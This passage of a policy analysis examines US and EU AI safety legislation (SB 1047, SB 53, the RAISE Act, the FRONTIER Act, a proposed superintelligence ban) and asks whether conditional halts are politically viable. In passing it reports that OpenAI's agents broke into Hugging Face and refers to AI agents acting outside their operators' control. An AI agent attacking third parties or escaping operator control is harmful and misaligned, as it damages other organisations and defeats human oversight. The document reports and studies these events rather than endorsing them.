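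Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. But Lasher was the favourite, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same regulation in Congress. The head of Public First said before the vote, "We win either way." Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that future candidates would shy away from calls for AI safety.

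The spending may have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that such groups partly want to signal that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input will become targets. Bores had already complained about this.

The primary came too late to affect any of the laws. Leading the Future was already raising money when Hochul negotiated the RAISE Act, though, and she faced an election the following year. She may have had this in mind when she asked for a weaker law, but the timing is weak evidence. Organised money might matter more than votes on this subject because a governor who signed a strong law would have greatly angered a few companies while pleasing many voters only slightly. In one poll that Rogelberg cites, 57% of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits,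 but in another AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance.

### The laws asked for less

New York offers the clearest comparison because Governor Hochul considered both a strong and a weak version of the RAISE Act in the same negotiations. The legislature, the evidence of danger and the companies' existing policies were the same for both. City & State reported that she rejected the strong version and proposed SB 53's wording instead. This shows that she wanted a weaker law, but the rewrite changed much else besides the release ban, so it doesn't show that the ban was the part she most wanted to remove.

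Wiener presented SB 53 as a retreat from SB 1047, though the bills were a year apart and other things had changed too. When he announced the July 2025 version, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Under SB 1047, the state could have recovered damages from a developer whose model caused a disaster. By September, Wiener had also cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the result as "much narrower than its predecessor".

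Even so, many business groups stayed opposed. The committee's list of opponents in September 2025 includes Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Business Software Association. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The three groups wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They also complained, as they had over SB 1047, that the bill left out dangerous models from small developers. Covering those models would have renewed opposition from the start-up founders who had protested in 2024.

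SB 53's supporters included Anthropic, the state's main labour federation, the University of California and many AI safety groups. Two of its three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. SB 53, the weaker bill, therefore kept SB 1047's supporters and gained the full support of one leading developer, Anthropic, but it did not win over the industry as a whole.

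While Wiener was weakening SB 53 by removing other provisions, he added a duty for companies to "comply with" their own frameworks. Newsom signed the bill with that duty in it, and Hochul accepted the same wording in the RAISE Act. Both governors were willing to enforce commitments that companies had written themselves.

### Companies already had frameworks

Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to codify the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In its endorsement, Anthropic also said the law would formalise what it and many rivals already did.

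Companies' safety frameworks can't explain why the bills had different outcomes in 2024 and 2025, because companies had them in both years. Anthropic's letter to Newsom in August 2024 compared SB 1047's protocols with the policies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and sixteen companies had promised safety frameworks in Seoul three months earlier.

Companies' existing safety frameworks help to explain which part of SB 1047 survived. A company that already has a framework gives up little when a law requires one, and gains if the law also binds less careful competitors. Anthropic made this argument in 2025, writing that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. That incentive remained after the bill passed. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and gave competition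 as the reason.

But having a framework did not guarantee a company's support. OpenAI had one throughout and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The law also had requirements that went beyond existing policies, including incident reports and quarterly summaries for the state.

### The expert report

Newsom complained in his veto message that SB 1047 lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis". A year later, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office described the Working Group's report as based on "an empirical, science-based analysis" and said that SB 53 responded to it. The group's three leaders welcomed the law in the same announcement. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState.

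The report clearly made it easier for Newsom to defend signing a law with the same compute threshold he had criticised, because he could point to experts he had appointed. His veto letter had opened by citing California's 32 leading AI companies as a reason for care, and the announcement of SB 53 cited the same 32 as evidence of the state's dominance.

However, the report did not determine what the law should contain. MultiState was struck by how closely the report's principles matched the final version of SB 1047. Yet Newsom signed SB 53 after its audit requirement had been removed, and with the kind of revenue test that the group had advised against. He could have cited the same report in favour of SB 53 if the bill had kept the audit.

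New York had no equivalent report when Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, but Newsom had already signed SB 53. MultiState (2025) predicted that SB 53 would make it politically easier for her to sign, and she started her rewrite from its wording. The Working Group may therefore have influenced New York indirectly, through a law that followed only some of its advice.

### Growing evidence of danger

In 2024 Lofgren and Eshoo criticized SB 1047 for lacking a basis in evidence. By the summer of 2025, Google and OpenAI had reported warning signs in their own models, which weakened that objection. Wiener's office cited AI companies' own reports of "concerning capability jumps".

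But the laws grew weaker as this evidence accumulated, which suggests that it did not drive the legislation. Between July and September 2025, SB 53 lost its audit requirement and its duty to report crossed thresholds, and New York repealed its release ban the following March. The evidence may have persuaded some politicians that they needed a law, but it did not persuade the governors to ask for a strong one.

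Incidents seem to have moved companies more than test results did. OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 only after its own agents had attacked another company, and 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. California received the request in the last days of the legislative session, with little time left to act. The Next Web reported that Lehane called in the same month for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing.

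### The threat from Washington

Congress considered blocking state AI laws in the summer of 2025, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws in December, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

The threat of federal preemption gave states a reason to pass similar laws, because opponents of state laws complained most about a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the RAISE Act because it largely matched California's law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the similarity might ease the burden on developers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the New York law.

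Federal pressure is a good explanation of why New York copied California, but a poor one of why California's law was weak to begin with. The pressure predated Trump's order, since MultiState had suggested in October that matching laws would help to answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Newsom's office cited the federal government's failure to act as a reason for SB 53, but the federal government had also failed to act in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047.

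### Why a halt survived in Europe

Industry bodies lobbied against the outside assessments in the EU Code's third draft, but the drafters kept the commitment not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code.

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The second complaint has some substance, because the Code's drafters added duties that the Act does not spell out. These duties apply only to signatories, who must define risk tiers for their own models and hold back any whose risks are unacceptable.

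The main difference between California and the EU is that SB 1047's opponents had no new duties after Newsom vetoed the bill, while Meta refused to sign the Code and is still bound by the AI Act. A company that is bound by the Act either way may find it cheaper to promise to stop under criteria it writes itself than to prove compliance another way. The Code is therefore evidence that companies will accept a conditional halt once a binding law is in place, but not that a legislature would vote for one.

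The EU AI Act is a better counterexample to the idea that such limits can't pass. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024, and it lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model whether or not the provider has signed anything. But that power is one article in a very long law about many uses of AI, whereas the release ban was close to the centre of SB 1047. Also, no single official could veto the Act.

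### How much three linked cases can show

New York's first bill borrowed SB 1047's initial threshold and release ban, and the state's final law borrowed SB 53's wording. Hochul's decision partly followed Newsom's, so the two decisions are not fully independent evidence of whether a ban can become law.

Newsom and Hochul also had similar incentives. Newsom was widely expected to run for president and governed the state with the most AI companies. Hochul was preparing for re-election and wanted to attract the industry. Governors without these concerns might have treated the ban differently.

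The release ban also never reached a governor on its own. SB 1047 combined it with audits, damages and a new state board, and the first RAISE bill combined it with much larger fines and wider coverage. If a legislature had sent either governor SB 53 with only a release ban added, the decision would have been much better evidence about the ban. Both governors decided before OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a legal power to pause or block models, so their choices are weak evidence of what a governor would do with the companies' support.

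## Are the disclosure laws a first step or a ceiling?

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither state's law can stop a dangerous release. On the first-step view, disclosure makes stricter duties easier to adopt, because officials learn to read frameworks, companies' reports supply evidence, and a legislature can strengthen an existing duty more easily than it can create a new one. On the ceiling view, regulation stops at a disclosure standard that companies accept, and Congress then uses that standard to override stronger state laws, which is known as pre-emption.

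Later bills will be one way to test the two views. If the first-step view is right, they should take some of the decision about how dangerous a model may be away from developers. If the ceiling view is right, they should repeat the disclosure duties and bar states from adding to them.

### Follow-up bills in the states

The best evidence that the disclosure laws are a first step comes from New York. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the final RAISE Act, its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced two bills to strengthen it. One, S10456, would require DIGIT, the state's new AI office, to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 that set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks. The stated purpose is "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). DIGIT would have to consider other jurisdictions' laws, which would include the EU's, and review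 its standards every year.

S10456 sets no capability threshold, but it would probably let the office set one. Companies now choose what to promise in their frameworks, and the RAISE Act obliges them to comply with those frameworks. Suppose the office required every framework to bar the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside experts had failed to defeat its safeguards. The Attorney General could then fine a company that broke that rule.

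The deployment ban that Hochul had removed also used the word "unreasonable", and she had complained that the original bill lacked specificity. S10456 partly addresses her complaint because the office would have to say what the standard requires before a company could violate it.

Gounardes's other bill, S10373, would require each large developer to hire a third-party verifier every year to check whether the company had complied with its own framework. Developers would still make all the decisions about danger, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. But the verifier would also have to report where the framework needs more clarity or detail, and whether the company's public statements about catastrophic risk match what the verifier found (New York State Senate, 2026). From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the office could do the work.

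Both bills began in the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. If the legislature does not pass them by the end of 2026, they will lapse, and Gounardes would have to introduce them again in January. The governor, who has already rejected one substantive standard, would also have to sign them.

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, requires independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. In September 2026 California took up two measures on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and its governor ordered research into ways to shut down AI agents that act outside their operators' control.

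These measures somewhat support the first-step view, because states returned to the subject within months and mostly tried to add outside checks. However, when an auditor checks a company against its own promises, the company still decides what to promise. Of the New York and Illinois measures, only S10456 would clearly change that, and it is the least certain to pass.

### Federal pressure on state laws

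The Trump administration has tried to stop states from going further than California, and sometimes from going even as far. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI laws the administration finds "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no power to eliminate state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and money, but SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

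In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that "impose undue burdens", Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. The proposal also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, so it would have removed state rules without putting a comparable regulator in their place.

A Utah bill doesn't fit the simplest version of the ceiling view. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection and no release ban. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House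 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration would have had less reason to fight this bill if it had seen disclosure as an acceptable compromise. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Colorado offers more support for the ceiling view, because the state gave up substantive duties and kept disclosure while facing a federal lawsuit. It passed a broader AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's law is not a frontier safety law, and the state may have had other reasons to change it.

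The White House accord of September 2026, the administration's arrangement with leading AI companies, is voluntary and doesn't displace any state law. Opponents of regulation could still cite it as a reason for Congress to do nothing more.

Congress has been less willing than the White House to override state laws without offering anything in return. After the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried again through the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In June 2026, two House members proposed a bargain in which states would lose some power and the largest developers would take on federal duties.

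### A federal law in exchange for state powers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and undergo an independent audit every six months. Lawyers at DLA Piper thought these duties drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

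Two technology trade groups supported the draft despite its compulsory audits, which suggests that the industry values pre-emption highly. Unions and consumer groups objected. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft took the "current floor on state AI legislation" and turned it into "a federal ceiling", ArcaMax reported. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze and warned that the technology industry would use it in court against state measures. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia have also opposed federal efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

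The authors then split the draft into 11 bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party.

#### Who would have to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts the developers above it into three tiers. All must report incidents and publish a basic report with each release. "Large" developers, which must also have a framework, are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. "Very large" developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

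The spending test changes which developers have the full duties. A start-up that has spent $1.2 billion on AI and earned $60 million would need a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years would need one under SB 53 but not under the bill. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't bring in a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model under the AI Act.

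#### What licensed verifiers would assess

A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, as in SB 53. The developer would still choose its own risk thresholds, but an Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill doesn't specify whether these could include a capability threshold. Because the requirements must cover how developers identify thresholds, the Under Secretary could plausibly try to specify one, and a company could reply that the bill covers only the thresholds the company already uses.

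The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly outside audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. For example, if a company promised in its framework to use a filter against cyberattacks and then switched on a poor one, the auditor might find that it had kept its promise, while the verifier could report that the filter was inadequate.

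The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is not chosen by the developer, but it may still permit large risks. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a one in ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass a simple comparison of expected values. A verifier could give disasters more weight, since the bill requires it to consider probability and magnitude without specifying how to combine them. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence.

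Verifiers would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill does not expressly require the company to make the corrections. Companies would also choose their own verifiers and might prefer lenient ones, although a verifier could lose its licence if it approved models that turned out not to meet the standard.

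#### The emergency halt

The July text contains a conditional halt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is broader than SB 1047's ban, which exempted training and evaluation. An order would also cover modified versions of the model. By default, it would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the model's output, so a company couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

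The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the company asked for a hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary would have until the fortieth to decide. The provisional order would lapse by the forty-fifth day, so the Secretary might have only five days to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding based on current facts. A court could review the final order, which would stay in force during the review unless the judge suspended it. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

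The bill itself sets the condition for a halt, so a company cannot change it. It defines a catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, and an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present even if the disaster is not close, so "imminent" might add little. A company would surely argue in court that Congress meant more by the word.

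This halt is not a tripwire, though, because it would be discretionary and no capability level fixed in advance would trigger it. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary "may" then act and would not have to. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

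| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content of frameworks | Ten matters to describe | Requirements set by the Commerce Department |
| Yearly audit of compliance | No | Yes |
| Outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | No | Yes, for very large developers |
| Theft of a model's weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt |
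| Maximum fine for breaking a framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Court order to comply | Not provided for | Available |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in this bill |

The federal bill is stronger than SB 53 on most of these points. It also adopts New York's registration rule and raises the daily penalty for a missing statement from $1,000 to $10,000. The state laws did serve as a model for stricter duties, which fits the first-step view. But the bill would also have stopped the states from passing further laws of this kind.

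### What states would lose

Section 9 of the July text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this as matching pre-emption to the functions the federal act takes over. Unlike the June draft, the July text sets no end date for this ban.

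It is unclear whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force under the federal bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the June draft would not override them. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". Companies could answer that the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and a court would have to decide.

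The bill would clearly block Gounardes's verification bill, which falls within the second area. S10456 is harder to classify, because minimum standards for a framework are not quite a disclosure rule or an audit rule.

A ban on release like SB 1047's might fall outside the clause, since it would not require a company to disclose, audit or report anything. States would then lose the weaker duties but keep the power to impose the strongest one, an odd result that the sponsors probably did not intend. Another clause protects state rules on the use of AI only if they place no duties on developers over matters such as release, and a company would cite it to argue that Congress meant to keep states out. Even if a ban survived, state officials would have lost the audits and incident reports they need to learn about a dangerous model.

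States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on such laws, so section 9 would probably not stop it. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue companies for violating the federal duties and seek court orders, which SB 53 does not provide for.

### The November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought that the pieces of the June package could reach a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing, and that these measures could move quickly. He didn't include a power to halt models among the points of agreement.

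The November elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses, changed the bargain. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

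A federal floor would remove most of the ceiling view's case against the bill, but courts or officials would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If a state gave companies 15 days to report incidents but covered many more kinds of incident than a federal law with a 72-hour limit, neither law would clearly be stricter.

A floor would also take away much of what the industry stood to gain. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a panel on 1 December that the "real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies that would accept audits in return for one national rule have less reason to accept them if New York can still add its own. OpenAI's call in September for mandatory national rules is compatible with either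 arrangement, but the company may well want those rules to replace state ones, since a year earlier it asked California to accept federal agreements in place of the state's own requirements.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which Trahan would have to reintroduce the bill. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. It is also well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A version that protects stronger state laws would therefore need some Republican support and, most likely, the signature of Trump, who in a 2025 order asked Congress to forbid state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

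## Does the record show that conditional limits are the politically viable kind?

Karnofsky called if-then commitments "an appealing compromise" in his Carnegie Endowment essay, because people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same rule. Suppose obeying a halt would cost a company $2 billion, and its executives see a 5% chance that one of their models will cross the threshold in the next few years. They would expect the rule to cost them $100 million, while a ban that starts today would cost them the full $2 billion. Someone who thinks the threshold is a year away can support the same rule because they expect it to stop a dangerous model soon.

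The record since then seems to support his view. California, New York and the EU have all written if-then frameworks into law or an official code, while Congress has not passed a ban or a pause. The order of events also fits his advice. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments, and suggested that they encourage companies to develop their own. SB 53 goes a little further than he suggested by making the frameworks compulsory.

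### Frameworks became law, but halts mostly did not

California and New York kept the duties to publish a framework and comply with it, but their governors rejected the conditional halts that the legislatures had passed. This suggests that politicians found transparency acceptable, and that making the halts conditional did little to help them become law.

Supporters can correctly reply that a law requiring a company to follow its own framework makes any halt in that framework legally enforceable, even though no legislator voted for the halt. But a company can write a framework without binding safeguards, as Gallagher says Anthropic did, or remove a halt and explain the change afterwards. The reply is therefore strongest for a company that already wants to bind itself.

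The timing of the defeats is also some evidence against the claim. Conditional limits should be easiest to pass while the danger looks remote, because doubters then expect the limits to affect them least. Karnofsky published his essay the month after California's legislature passed SB 1047, and wrote that even the best models did not seem close to his tripwire. Companies that agreed with him had little reason to expect the ban to stop a release soon, but several fought the bill anyway, and the governor vetoed it.

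One explanation is that SB 1047 contained much besides the ban. Another is that the ban depended on "unreasonable risk", which a court would have interpreted after the fact. Executives can estimate the chance that a model will pass a test they designed more easily than the chance that a judge will call its risk unreasonable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accepted the EU Code's halt, which lets each company write the criteria. If that is why they accepted it, companies find a conditional limit easier to accept when they control the condition, but that control also weakens the limit.

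### Narrow bans pass too

Legislatures also pass limits that apply whether or not a danger has appeared. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment), building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December, according to the National Law Review. A company can't make most of these practices lawful by adding safeguards.

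American voters have also passed unconditional limits on the data centers that AI runs in. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that over 40 ballot measures restricting data centers passed in November. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a lower figure, about 33 of roughly 45. He warns against reading the results as votes on AI research, because the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

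| Limit | Does it wait for a danger? | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's ban on use and release | Yes | Nearly all uses of the largest models | Vetoed |
| First RAISE bill's ban on deployment | Yes | Nearly all uses of the largest models | Repealed |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Only if the framework does | Large developers | Law in both states |
| EU Code's Measure 4.2 | Yes, on the company's own criteria | Signatories' most capable models | Accepted by signatories |
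| Article 93 of the AI Act | Yes, as the Commission judges it | Any general-purpose model on the market | Law |
| AI Act's prohibited practices | Mostly no | A short list of uses | Law |
| Local limits on data centers | No | Construction in one area | Most measures passed |

The breadth and cost of a limit explain these results better than whether it is conditional. Few large companies depend on social scoring, so a ban on it draws little powerful opposition. A ban on releasing risky models, even a conditional one, threatens the main product of the richest companies in the industry. Article 93 fits this explanation least well, since it is broad and potentially expensive, but legislators passed it as one article of a very long law.

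The states' disclosure duties also fit the explanation. They apply even to a large developer whose models are all harmless, and legislators accepted them because they cost little to comply with. Making a limit conditional also lowers the cost of compliance, and the conditional form probably contributes no more than that.

### The case for a ban

People who want to prohibit the most advanced AI object that a company will set its own threshold too high, or find out too late that it has crossed the threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made this argument for a bill they introduced in September 2026. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," Sanders said in a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New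 Federal Agency*. Casar said that relying on a company's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Events in 2026 partly support them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the company had placed any model at Critical for cyberattack. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in the year its models were approaching it. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd describes a related problem. People quickly come to see as normal the abilities that would have worried them a couple of years earlier. He concludes that governments and companies should address this weakness in tripwires by agreeing on red lines in advance, each with a planned response.

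But the thresholds do sometimes have an effect. By early September, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and delayed Astra to add safeguards, though these steps were modest and the company could reverse them. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' office still claimed at the time that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to back up its promises to pause.

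Karnofsky had conceded part of the objection in 2024. He wrote that probably nobody will ever be able to completely rule out a dangerous ability in a model, so the approach is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risk is huge and imminent. Some of the people his compromise leaves out now work at the companies. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, thinks the risk from present models is low but puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

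The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, and after that companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already released. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution.

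Even this bill uses capability thresholds. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and Roll Call reports that it would also ban "precursor" abilities such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or deceiving people. Unlike in an if-then framework, Congress would set the thresholds, and no safeguard would make a system above them lawful.

Under an if-then framework, a company may continue until a danger appears, but under the pause it would have to wait until the government had rules. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, likewise calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support. That prohibition is also conditional, but the people who want to build superintelligence must show that the conditions are met.

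Writing a threshold into law would not end arguments over whether a model has crossed it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the newly released Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary's definition, a prosecutor might have argued that Astra was already illegal. The sponsors' press release of 23 September describes a higher threshold, AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

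The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee, and neither chamber had passed it by early November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and original sponsor, wants her party to take it up on the first day of the next Congress. An earlier Sanders bill would have halted construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate, 2026). It went to committee in March.

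Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act either, so its votes don't show which form is more viable. Who supports each bill is better evidence. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and Crowell & Moring reports that Democrats and Republicans both support bills that would require frameworks from frontier developers. The ban's leading sponsors are progressives. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach".

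This is the best American evidence that conditional limits are politically viable, though the industry's support for a federal framework law may depend on whether it overrides state laws.

### What the polls measure

Voters are more willing to accept a ban than Congress is. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Support for a brief description of a bill often falls once opponents campaign against it.

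The result is not new, however. In September 2023, before SB 1047 existed, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. According to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults that YouGov conducted for CBS between 16 and 18 September. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely. Respondents expected medical breakthroughs and thought the United States had to keep ahead of China. The two polls are compatible, because someone can want ordinary AI to continue while opposing a system that no one could control.

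An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Voters in both parties mostly agreed on that goal, but about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought the pace was too fast.

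None of these poll questions asked people to choose between a limit that applies now and one that applies only after a test finds a danger, so we can't tell from them whether conditional limits win more public support. The polls do weaken the argument that bans fail because the public won't accept them. Organised opposition and presidential resistance are better explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

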